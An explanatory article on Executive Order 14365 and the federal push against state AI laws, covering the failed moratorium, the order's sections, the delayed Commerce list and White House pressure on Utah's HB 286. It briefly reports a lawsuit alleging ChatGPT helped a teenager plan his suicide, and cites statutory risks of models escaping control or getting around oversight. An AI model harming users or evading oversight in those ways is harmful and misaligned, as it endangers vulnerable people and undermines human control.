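# Executive Order 14365: the December 2025 order against state AI laws and the lawsuit threats that followed

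## State AI laws before the order and Congress's refusals to override them

On December 11, 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", which directs United States federal agencies to act against state laws on artificial intelligence (AI). According to *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a White House fact sheet released that day, the Attorney General must set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. The Secretary of Commerce must publish an evaluation of them and withhold some federal broadband money from states that have them. Trump issued the order after supporters of a federal override of these laws had failed twice in one year to get it through Congress.

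### What an executive order can do to a state law

An executive order is a written instruction from the president, usually to executive branch officials and agencies. The Constitution does not mention such orders, and no statute grants a general power to issue them, but presidents have done so since George Washington. An order has the force of law only if it rests on a power that Article II of the Constitution gives the president or that Congress has delegated (Richards 2021, *Executive Orders*, Congressional Research Service). A later president can generally revoke it. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies act, allows challengers to sue over what an agency does to carry out an order, but not over the president's own conduct.

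State governments do not answer to the president, but federal law can displace state laws under the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution. The clause makes the Constitution, federal laws made in pursuance of it, and treaties supreme, and it binds state judges to follow them over any contrary state law. The framers wrote it to fix a defect in the Articles of Confederation, the earlier charter under which federal statutes did not bind state courts unless the state legislature implemented them.

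Preemption is the displacement of state law by valid federal law. According to the Constitution Annotated's *Article VI Supreme Law* (2022), Congress can preempt state law expressly, by writing into a statute that states may not regulate some matter, or by implication, through field or conflict preemption. Field preemption occurs when federal regulation of a subject is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that courts infer no room for state rules. Conflict preemption occurs when nobody could comply with both laws, or when the state law is an obstacle to a federal objective. Since a 1947 Supreme Court decision, courts have started from a presumption against preemption, which gives way only if Congress made its intention to override the states "clear and manifest".

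The Supremacy Clause does not list presidential orders or agency regulations among the kinds of law that override state law. The Heritage Foundation's *Supremacy Clause* explains that courts treat a regulation as federal law because the agency made it under power that Congress delegated. An executive order could have the same force if it rested on a statute that let the president set rules for AI, but Congress had passed no such statute by December 2025. The order therefore left every state AI law in force when it was signed. The president could tell agencies to bring lawsuits, attach conditions to grants and propose rules under statutes they already administered, but each of those steps needs its own legal basis.

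### The laws on the books

In 2025, all 50 states introduced AI legislation and 38 adopted or enacted around 100 measures, according to the count used by the Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), a group of left-leaning House Democrats. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) gives a lower figure of more than 70 laws in 27 states, from an advocacy group called the Transparency Coalition. The counts probably differ because they used different definitions of an AI law. Many of the laws are narrow. Some limit deepfakes (convincing fake images, audio or video) in elections or pornography, and Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 protects musicians against AI copies of their voices. California passed the most AI laws in 2025, followed by the Republican-led states of Texas, Montana, Utah and Arkansas.

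Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 is the broadest of these laws. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it on May 17, 2024. It covers "high-risk" systems, which make, or are a substantial factor in making, consequential decisions about people, such as those on jobs, loans, school places, housing, health care or insurance. It aims to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defines as any condition in which the use of an AI system "results in an unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of a protected characteristic. Because the definition includes "impact", a system can fall within it even if nobody meant to discriminate. Trump later criticised this wording in his order, on the ground that it might push models towards false results.

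The law requires developers, who build or substantially modify high-risk systems, and deployers, who use them, to take reasonable care to protect consumers from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists the steps a careful business takes. A developer gives its customers the documentation they need to assess a system's impact, and publishes a statement of which high-risk systems it offers and how it manages their risks. If it learns that a system has caused discrimination, or is reasonably likely to have done so, it tells the state attorney general and known deployers within 90 days. A deployer runs a risk management programme, completes an impact assessment and reviews each system every year. It also tells people when a high-risk system is making a decision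 about them, and lets them correct wrong data and appeal adverse decisions, with human review where technically feasible.

If a business does these things, a court presumes that it took reasonable care unless the attorney general proves otherwise. Only the attorney general can enforce the act. Banks and insurers already subject to comparable rules count as compliant. A separate provision requires businesses to tell consumers when they are dealing with an AI system, whether or not the system is high-risk.

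The act was originally due to apply from February 1, 2026, a date many summaries still give, and Polis had urged lawmakers to revise or delay it before then. In a special session in August 2025, legislators failed to agree on substantive changes and postponed the act instead. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* replaces each mention of the old date with June 30, 2026. The AI company xAI later sued over the act, and the legislature went on to replace it.

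California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, addresses catastrophic risks from the most capable AI models. It applies to frontier developers, which train general-purpose models using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning, according to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws. The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. They must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical,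 biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's or user's control.

Large frontier developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The act protects employees who work on these risks when they report dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. The act sets no safety standard for models and gives no power to block a release, so it is mostly a disclosure law, though it also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they have published.

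SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it, and the Office of Emergency Services may let companies satisfy the act's incident-reporting rules by meeting an equivalent or stricter federal standard. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presented the act as filling a gap left by federal inaction.

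The third law is California's Assembly Bill 2013, signed in September 2024. From January 1, 2026, it requires developers of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) to post a high-level summary of their training data on their websites. The summary includes the datasets' sources or owners, how the datasets serve the system's purpose and roughly how many data points they contain, according to *California Legislature Passes Generative AI Training Data Transparency Bill*, a note by the law firm Pillsbury. Systems built for national security and available only to a federal entity are exempt. As Conventus Law pointed out, legislators did not define "high-level", and the law has no compliance mechanism or protection for trade secrets. Companies therefore have to guess how much they must reveal about training data they may regard as a trade secret.

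None of these three acts had taken effect when Trump signed the order. The two California laws took effect in January 2026, and Colorado's start date was still almost seven months away, so nobody could yet observe what the laws would cost or achieve.

### The ten-year moratorium

Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee made the first attempt in Congress to block state AI laws in May 2025, when they added a clause to the "One Big Beautiful Bill", the tax and spending package that carried much of Trump's agenda. Nextgov's *House budget bill would put 10-year pause on state AI regulation* (2025) reported that the clause would bar state and local governments from enforcing their own rules on AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems" for ten years. The clause set no federal rules to replace the state ones. The House passed the package on May 22.

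The Senate was considering the package under budget reconciliation, which lets it pass a bill by simple majority but excludes provisions without a real effect on the budget. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on federal funding. His June 5 version tied it to $500 million in new funds for the Broadband Equity Access and Deployment Program (BEAD), which pays states to extend high-speed internet, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that revised language later in June still put the whole $42 billion program at risk. Trump's order would also use broadband funding to put pressure on states.

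Microsoft and Meta made the moratorium a top priority, and Trump's technology advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks backed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Supporters based their case on interstate commerce. Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, told reporters that AI "doesn't understand state borders" and that the country could not have a patchwork of 50 rules. Opponents included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and organisations from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress, according to *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from Cantwell's side of the Senate Commerce Committee. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reported that Republican objectors in the Senate thought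 their own states had good laws that they did not want to lose, and disliked the threat to internet grants. In the House, Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia warned that she would vote against the entire package if the moratorium stayed in.

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, which had passed the ELVIS Act, was the pivotal senator. She and Cruz agreed to shorten the pause to five years and exempt certain state laws. She then abandoned the agreement and, with Cantwell and others, offered an amendment to delete the provision. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 early on July 1, 2025.

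The 99-1 vote, which opponents of preemption have cited ever since, overstates their strength. Cruz himself voted to delete the provision after his compromise collapsed, as Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* noted, and the only vote against deletion came from Thom Tillis, a Republican who opposed the wider budget bill. Cruz had proposed a voice vote, which would have left no count, but Blackburn asked for a recorded one. The result shows that almost no senator would defend this moratorium after the deal failed. It is much weaker evidence of how senators would vote on a federal AI law that replaced state rules with national ones, and Cantwell said after the vote that she wanted a federal framework.

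### The draft order and the defence bill

The White House returned to the idea within weeks, this time through the executive branch. Its AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025 called for agencies to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding AI-related funding. The plan also asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telephone networks, to examine whether state AI rules interfered with its work. The administration promised to leave alone state laws that were not "unduly restrictive to innovation", but barely explained the phrase. In Bloomberg Government's *Trump Plan Thwarting State AI Laws to Spur Preemption Fights* (2025), Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI said much depended on which funds the administration meant. A condition on genuinely AI-related grants would be narrow, while one on broadband money would be "a much larger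 cudgel".

Trump pressed Congress again on November 18. He complained on social media that state overregulation threatened the growth from AI investment, and he suggested adding a ban on state AI laws to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress treats as must-pass. The next day, a draft of an executive order began to circulate. It ran to six pages and had the title "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy".

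The draft already contained the main elements of the later order: a litigation task force, a published list of objectionable laws, conditions on BEAD money, proceedings at the FCC and the Federal Trade Commission, and a proposal for legislation. Hendrix (2025), in *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws*, reported that the drafters singled out recent laws in California and Colorado and blamed them on a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy", meaning that people stoke alarm to obtain rules that suit themselves. Transformer's *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* noted that the instruction to attack state laws as unconstitutional regulation of interstate commerce closely resembled an argument that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had published in September.

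A White House official called talk of an order speculation. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *Draft Executive Order Seeks to Short-Circuit AI State Regulation* that the administration was reportedly holding the draft back while Congress debated the defence bill. Even unsigned, the draft gave legislators reason to think the president would act if they did not. "The President cannot preempt state laws through an executive order, full stop," said Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, objecting to the draft.

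Republicans divided much as they had in the summer. Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas spoke out against preemption, as did the conservative activist Mike Davis. According to Axios' *White House floats executive order to rein in state AI laws* (2025), their complaint was that it would be a bailout for Big Tech. Republicans in Congress again worried about their states' internet grants. Among Democrats, the Progressive Caucus voted by a supermajority to oppose any preemption language in the defence bill, warning of a regulatory vacuum. In *Letter Opposing AI Moratorium and Proposed AI Preemption Executive Order*, Representative Doris Matsui (2025) and other House members rejected both the moratorium and an order that would use federal funds to coerce states.

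Much of the disagreement was over whether to preempt state laws before a national standard was in place. Supporters of preemption held that a company could not sensibly build one product for 50 legal regimes, and that delay would help Chinese competitors. Many opponents accepted that a national standard might be desirable but would not give up state protections until one existed. Some of the texts that circulated in Congress that autumn paired preemption with federal standards, but these were too narrow to resolve the disagreement.

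Sacks led the push to include preemption in the defence bill, with the support of Republican congressional leaders. Meta, OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had argued for a preemptive federal standard. Members of the armed services committees in both chambers resisted. On December 2 the Senate majority leader, John Thune, said that both sides were "kind of dug in", and his House counterpart, Steve Scalise, conceded that the bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision, according to Insurance Journal's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Scalise added that supporters were looking for another way to pass it.

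Trump signed the order nine days later. In the Oval Office he said that investment would go elsewhere if companies "had to get 50 different approvals from 50 different states". Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* reported that populist conservatives from his own movement had brought two alternative drafts to the White House that week but failed to change his mind. Andreessen Horowitz celebrated the signing. Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, texted Axios that Sacks, having "face-planted twice" in Congress, was now misleading the president about preemption.

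## What the executive order says, section by section

The order Trump signed has nine sections and just under 1,400 words, according to Bullock's *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (2025). Sections 1 and 2 set out Trump's reasons and a policy, sections 3 to 8 give instructions to federal officials, and section 9 limits the legal effect of the rest.

### The complaints and the policy

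In Section 1 of *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), Trump presents AI as a race with adversaries that American companies can win only if they are "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". He also makes three complaints about state laws.

He wrote that state-by-state regulation creates "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", which makes compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. The order does not estimate the cost. In its fact sheet, the White House said state legislatures had introduced over 1,000 AI bills. *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025) reports that David Sacks, Trump's Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, said at the signing that over 100 of them had passed. By Sacks's figures, roughly nine in ten of the bills had not passed and so imposed no duties on anyone.

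Trump also complained that state laws increasingly require companies to "embed ideological bias within models". His one example was Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205. He argued that a company might have to let its model give wrong answers to avoid any "differential treatment or impact". The statute says "unlawful differential treatment or impact", but he left out "unlawful". On Bullock's reading, the word matters because the Colorado law could require an untruthful output only where another valid law already did.

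Finally, Trump objected that state laws sometimes "impermissibly regulate beyond State borders". He gave no example. The worry is that a developer usually builds one model for the whole country, so one state's rule can change what customers in the other 49 receive.

The signed version drops the November draft's attack on California's SB 53 and a passage that dismissed catastrophic risk from AI as speculation. Bullock thought the change made it "merely probable", rather than "virtually certain", that the administration would go after SB 53.

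Trump calls on Congress to pass a law that sets a national standard and forbids conflicting state laws. He writes that the law should also protect children, prevent censorship, respect copyright and safeguard communities. Until Congress passes one, he directs the administration to check "the most onerous and excessive" state laws.

Section 2 is a single sentence that makes it United States policy to sustain and enhance "global AI dominance through a minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI". Officials are to judge state laws against this policy, although it describes an aim and contains no test. The order does not define an AI law or an onerous one, or explain how to measure a burden. Summaries have tended to supply a standard that the order lacks. Fortune (2026) described the targets as state laws that are more than "minimally burdensome", but the order uses those words to describe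 the federal framework that Trump wants, not to set a threshold for the states. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group, put "overly burdensome" in quotation marks in *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI … What Does it Mean?*, but the phrase does not appear in the order. The group was right that a great deal depends on how officials interpret their instructions. Almost any law that costs an AI company money could conflict with the policy if officials read it broadly, but very few would if they read it narrowly.

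### The instructions to federal officials

The order sets its deadlines in days. Counted from December 11, 2025, they give the dates below.

| Section | Official responsible | Required act | Deadline | Does it depend on the Commerce evaluation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Attorney General | Set up the AI Litigation Task Force | January 10, 2026 | No |
| 4 | Secretary of Commerce | Publish the evaluation of state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | This is the evaluation |
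| 5(a) | Secretary of Commerce, through the Assistant Secretary for Communications and Information | Issue a notice that denies BEAD non-deployment funds to states with onerous laws | March 11, 2026 | Yes |
| 5(b) | All executive departments and agencies | Determine whether they may attach AI conditions to discretionary grants | None | Partly |
| 6 | Chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Open a proceeding on a federal reporting and disclosure standard | 90 days after Commerce publishes the evaluation | Yes, for the deadline |
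| 7 | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Issue a policy statement on AI models and deceptive practices | March 11, 2026 | No |
| 8 | Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, with the Assistant to the President for Science and Technology | Prepare a recommendation for legislation | None | No |

The task force's only job is to challenge state AI laws that are inconsistent with the policy in section 2. A court will not strike down a law for departing from a president's policy, so the Attorney General also needs a legal ground. The order suggests two, that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt it. It also includes any law that is "otherwise unlawful in the Attorney General's judgment", which leaves room for claims based on the First Amendment or a federal statute. The Attorney General's judgment determines only whether the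 government sues. Latham & Watkins' *AI Executive Order Targets State Laws and Seeks Uniform Federal Standards* (2025) pointed out that the Attorney General seems free to choose among targets, and took the order's mention of Colorado's act as a sign that it could be the first.

Section 4 requires the Secretary of Commerce to identify onerous state laws that conflict with the order's policy, and laws that should be referred to the task force. The two groups may differ, since a law can be burdensome but legal. At a minimum, the evaluation must cover laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may compel developers or deployers to disclose information in a way that would violate the First Amendment (which limits the government's power to make people speak) or another part of the Constitution. The final version added a sentence that lets the Secretary also identify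 state laws that promote innovation.

The BEAD notice under section 5(a) concerns broadband money left over after the administration changed the program's rules in 2025. It must make states whose AI laws Commerce lists as onerous ineligible for non-deployment funds, the part of that money left for uses other than building networks, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". The notice must also justify this by describing how fragmented state AI rules threaten broadband projects and the AI applications that rely on fast networks. Bullock read this justification as an attempt to manufacture a connection between AI and broadband, and found it hard to take seriously.

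Section 5(b) extends the idea to discretionary grants across the government, where Congress has left agencies some choice over who gets the money. Agencies must assess their programs and determine whether they may require states not to enact an AI law that conflicts with the policy. A state that already has such a law would have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it during the grant period, but could enforce it again afterward. Section 5(b) does not order agencies to impose these conditions.

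The order gives the FCC more discretion than the FTC. Under section 6, the FCC's chairman must open a proceeding to determine "whether to adopt" a federal disclosure standard for AI models that preempts conflicting state laws. The commission could decide against a standard and still comply. The FTC's policy statement under section 7 "must explain the circumstances under which" the FTC Act's ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that require changes to truthful outputs. This wording presupposes that such circumstances exist. The theory is that a company deceives its customers when it alters a truthful answer, so a state that requires the alteration requires what federal law forbids. The FTC (2026) later sought public comment on a proposed statement.

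Section 8 directs Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, to draft a recommendation for a uniform federal framework that preempts conflicting state laws. The framework would have no legal force unless Congress enacted it. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reports that the White House issued a four-page version in March 2026 and that the three items due on March 11 were still outstanding in late April.

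The order gave Sacks's office a role in each of sections 3 to 8. The Attorney General, the Secretary of Commerce and the heads of the two commissions had to consult him, but they made the decisions. The only document he was responsible for was the legislative recommendation, which he was to write with Kratsios. Casey Mock, who teaches technology policy at Duke University, argued in the National Education Policy Center's *Tomorrow's Mess* that the order gave Sacks "extraordinary power" to decide which laws the administration would attack, although the order's text gave him less power than that.

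### How the instructions fit together

Several of these instructions depend on the Commerce evaluation. It identifies possible targets for the task force, determines which states the BEAD notice affects, provides a list other agencies can use in their grant conditions, and starts the FCC's 90 days. If Commerce had published it on March 11, 2026, the FCC's deadline would have been June 9. If Commerce never published it, the BEAD notice would have no states to exclude and the FCC's 90 days would never start. The timing is awkward because the BEAD notice was due on the same day as the list it relies on.

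The evaluation does not change any state law's legal status. According to the law firm Baker Botts, invalidating a listed law would take litigation, and meaningful relief would depend on the Justice Department suing and a court granting an injunction, which could take months or years.

The task force can challenge state laws without waiting for Commerce's evaluation under section 4. Section 3 directs it to challenge laws that conflict with the policy, "including, if appropriate, those laws identified pursuant to section 4", so the evaluation is one source of cases and not a condition for bringing them. The deadlines support this reading, since the task force was due two months before the evaluation. A delay at Commerce could therefore hold up the broadband penalty while lawsuits went ahead.

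Lawsuits can also affect grants. Section 5(b) covers any AI law that conflicts with the policy, including one that the task force has challenged under section 3. The task force need not have won, so an agency could ask a state to stop enforcing a law while the case was still pending and, on a literal reading, even after a court had upheld it. The BEAD notice is narrower because it must exclude only states whose laws Commerce has identified as onerous.

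### What the exceptions cover

Under Section 8(b), the legislative recommendation "shall not propose preempting" "otherwise lawful" state AI laws on child safety, computing and data centre infrastructure, or a state government's own purchase and use of AI. The section also exempts "other topics as shall be determined", without naming who determines them. The infrastructure exception does not cover "generally applicable permitting reforms", so the recommendation could still propose general changes to building permits that would affect data centres.

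Trump's staff added this list after the November draft, and some early accounts treated it as a limit on the whole order. Hayes, Schenck and colleagues (2025), in *White House Executive Order Creates National AI Policy, Overriding States*, told clients of the law firm Fenwick that state AI laws on children and government use "will not be invalidated". The law firm Cooley likewise wrote at the start of *Showdown* (2025) that the administration would leave all three areas alone, although its later summary correctly describes the exceptions as part of the legislative proposal. Sacks encouraged the broader reading at the signing when he said of children's safety that "we're not pushing back on that". Mock, who had spoken to governors' offices, wrote that Sacks seemed to have been deliberately spreading misinformation on the point, particularly to Republican governors.

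The text supports only the narrow reading. Section 8(b) applies to "the legislative recommendation called for in subsection (a)", and sections 3, 4 and 5 contain no similar exception, so the task force could sue over a child safety law, and Commerce could put one on the list that costs states broadband money. Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* found no explicit promise that the Attorney General or federal agencies would spare laws on child safety or copyright. The exceptions also don't bind Congress. NCOSE noted that the House was already advancing bills that could override state laws on children's online safety, regardless of what Sacks and Kratsios recommended.

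Officials might still follow the exceptions by choice. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Well, At Least the Anti-States’ Rights AI EO Spares AI-CSAM Laws*, accepted that section 8(b) formally modifies only section 8(a) but predicted that the task force and the agencies would treat 8(b) as a guide. She was writing mainly about state laws against AI-generated sexual abuse images of children. Those laws mostly punish the people who make or share the images, so they put little burden on AI companies. She added that suing states over child protection would be politically disastrous, and that a small staff facing dozens of states would need some way to narrow its work.

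Pfefferkorn's case is strong for abuse images but weaker for child safety more broadly. As Bullock observed, the category is broad and poorly defined, and legislators could recast many of the laws the White House most dislikes as child safety measures. A law on chatbots that talk to teenagers, for example, might impose heavy duties on the companies the order is meant to help. Officials would then have to choose between the exception and the policy, and the order does not specify which takes priority. *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Sacks left his post in March 2026, which also weakened his spoken assurance.

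### The limits in section 9

Much of section 9 is standard wording for executive orders. Officials must carry out the order "consistent with applicable law and subject to the availability of appropriations", so it gives them no power beyond what Congress has granted and no new money to spend. The section also preserves the authority that agencies and their heads already hold by law. If the FCC has no statutory power over AI models, the instruction in section 6 does not create it.

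Section 9(c) provides that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States. An AI company could not use the order to sue the Secretary of Commerce for missing the March 11 deadline, nor could a state use it to enforce the child safety exception in court, even if the White House sent Congress a proposal that ignored the exception.

The clause does not protect agencies from claims based on other laws. If Commerce withheld broadband funds, a state could still argue that the department had gone beyond the statute that created the program or had violated the Constitution.

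### One disclosure law under every instrument

Suppose a state requires frontier developers to publish safety test results for each new model and to report serious incidents to the state's attorney general. Trump's signature on the order does not suspend that law. Developers must still comply, and the state can fine those that do not.

Commerce then reviews the law under section 4. The law compels disclosure but does not require a model to change its answers, so it falls outside the category about truthful outputs. If Commerce thinks the required reports may violate the First Amendment, it must identify the law in its evaluation. Even if it sees no constitutional problem, it can still call the law onerous because of the work involved. Section 4 covers "existing" laws and does not require updates, so Commerce could have left the law off the list without breaching the order if the state had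 passed it a month after the evaluation was published.

Once Commerce lists the disclosure law as onerous, the BEAD notice has to make the state ineligible for non-deployment funds, as far as federal law allows. The state could still receive money for laying cable. Another agency might offer it a three-year discretionary grant if it agrees not to enforce the law during that time. If the state refused, it might lose the grant, but the law would still apply.

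The Attorney General could sue at any time, whether or not the law was listed. The task force might argue that the law burdens developers in other states or forces them to speak. It would struggle to argue that existing federal regulations preempt the law unless it found one on the same subject. Developers would have to comply while the case continued, unless a judge blocked enforcement.

The FCC proceeding could affect this law more directly than most. Bullock expected section 6 to reach transparency statutes such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which both cover frontier developers, and the imaginary law is of the same kind. Opening the proceeding would change nothing by itself, but if the FCC adopted a valid federal standard that required fewer reports, it could preempt the state's extra requirements where they conflicted with that standard. The FTC statement would matter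 little here, because publishing a test result does not alter a model's output. It would matter more if legislators added a duty to adjust answers that the tests showed to be biased.

Under section 8, Sacks and Kratsios could recommend a federal act that overrides the law, but the law would stand until Congress passed one. If the legislature narrowed the law to chatbots for children, and it was otherwise lawful, the White House could no longer propose preempting it without departing from section 8(b). Commerce could still list the law, agencies could still attach conditions to the state's grants, and the Attorney General could still sue the state.

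## The Commerce Department's list and the pressure on state legislatures

The Commerce Department missed the March 11, 2026 deadline for its evaluation of state AI laws and still had not published it in late June. Meanwhile, White House officials pressed Republican state legislators to drop or change AI bills, most openly in Utah. New York and Illinois, both led by Democrats, enacted major AI laws anyway.

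### The overdue evaluation

Before the deadline, businesses and politicians expected the list to appear on time. S&P Global, a financial data company, called it a "road map" for the AI Litigation Task Force. Members of Congress tried to influence its contents. In a letter from the office of Rep. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, they told Commerce that "conflicting, burdensome, and imprudent" state rules threatened American leadership in AI. They added that laws of general applicability, which bind a business whether or not it uses AI, already protect consumers from many AI risks. If Commerce accepted that reasoning, it could call many AI-specific consumer laws onerous only because they overlapped with older ones.

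Commerce did not reply when Axios asked about the missing evaluation in April. A White House official said only that more progress would come in the weeks and months ahead. On June 22, Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, wrote in a Washington Legal Foundation commentary (WLF, 2026) that Commerce "has yet to publish" either the evaluation or the broadband notice. It is unclear whether the department published them later in the year.

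The Next Web (2026) contradicts this account, reporting on April 19 that Commerce had published the evaluation on the March deadline and flagged laws in Colorado, California and New York. That is very probably a mistake, since Axios found no evaluation five days later and Jung found none two months later. Commentators had predicted before the deadline that Commerce would flag laws in those three states, so the writer may have mistaken their predictions for Commerce's findings.

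The delay held up some parts of the order but not others. The broadband notice and the FCC's proceeding on a disclosure standard both depended on the list, and Jung described the FCC as "in limbo". The Justice Department set up its task force on January 9 without waiting for the list, and in April it joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's AI act. By early summer, a state with an AI law faced a real risk of litigation, but Commerce had not yet put it on a list that would cost it broadband money.

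Commerce has not explained why it was late. Axios observed that agencies had little time to devise new policies that could survive in court. That is a plausible reason, because a published list would give states reason to challenge the penalties attached to it. Matthew Ferraro, a partner at the law firm Crowell & Moring, told Axios that the administration was "still very much trying to find its footing" on AI regulation.

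### How a list could deter before it existed

Section 4 of the order covers existing laws, so Commerce could not have listed a bill that was still in committee. Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny*, published the week before the deadline, made this point and concluded that the most likely first targets were Colorado's act and the frontier AI laws of California and New York. But it also found that fear of angering the White House was discouraging Republican legislators who wanted to pass AI safety bills.

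Their caution was reasonable. Commerce could list a law enacted before it finished its evaluation, and it could add newer laws in a later edition. A listed state risked losing federal money, and because "onerous" was undefined, a sponsor could not be certain that a bill would stay off the list. Legislators with no interest in AI could have good reason to vote against a bill that might cost their districts money for internet access.

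A published list would have reduced some of this uncertainty. If Commerce had named only three states, legislators elsewhere could have judged the risk by comparing their bills with the listed laws. Until the department published its list, every AI bill remained a possible target. But the delay also made the threat less believable, and by late April Axios was reporting that the missed deadlines had raised doubts about how forcefully the administration could follow through.

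In Utah the delay made no difference, because the legislature abandoned its most ambitious AI bill five days before the list was due.

### What Utah's HB 286 required

Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, introduced House Bill 286 in the Utah Legislature in January 2026. The version that a House committee approved, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), resembles California's SB 53. It would have covered frontier developers and put most of its duties on the large ones, using almost the same thresholds for computing power and revenue as California. It also used California's figures for deaths, injuries and property damage to define catastrophic risk.

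Large developers would have had to write, publish and follow a "public safety plan". The plan would have had to explain how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It would also have had to cover risks from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Before releasing a new model, the company would have had to publish summaries of its risk assessments.

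Fiefia's bill would also have required a separate child protection plan from any large developer that ran a chatbot with at least a million monthly users and that minors were likely to use. The plan would have had to address the risk that the chatbot might treat a minor in a way that, if a person did it, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, injury or severe emotional distress. The definition expressly included self-harm. Fiefia told colleagues about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. According to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026), his family has sued OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot helped him plan his death.

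Companies would have had 15 days to report safety incidents to Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, and 24 hours to alert a law enforcement or public safety agency if a critical incident put people in imminent danger. The attorney general could have sought up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Employees who reported dangers would have had legal protection against retaliation.

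The bill did not tell developers how to build a model or what answers it should give. They could remove trade secrets and national security information from what they published. If the federal government created equivalent or stricter reporting rules, the state office could set up alternative ways to comply. Fiefia summarized the bill as asking companies to "just tell us how you're going to keep our kids safe", to explain how they would protect the public, and to report incidents (Cabrera, 2026, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*).

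### The White House memo and the end of the bill

The House Economic Development and Workforce Services Committee endorsed the bill 8–0 on January 27, according to the Utah House of Representatives (2026). Around the start of February, White House officials began urging Fiefia not to take it further. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the officials spoke with him several times over two weeks and offered no changes that would make the bill acceptable. One official reportedly said Fiefia could do nothing to make him happy.

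On February 12 the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs, which deals with state and local governments, wrote a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026). The office said it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and called it "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". It gave no legal argument, mentioned no particular clause and did not explicitly threaten to sue or withhold money. Axios reported that the memo went to Kirk Cullimore, the Republican majority leader of the state Senate, although the bill was still in the state House.

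Utah's Republicans disagreed about how to respond. Governor Spencer Cox said a week later that AI "regulation should be left to the states". He accepted that the country was competing with China to develop models, but said he would get involved "once you start selling sexualized chatbots to kids in my state". Fiefia called the memo the beginning of a "future partnership and dialogue". Michael McKell, the bill's sponsor in the Senate, said the White House had raised national security concerns, but he did not explain them when KUER asked.

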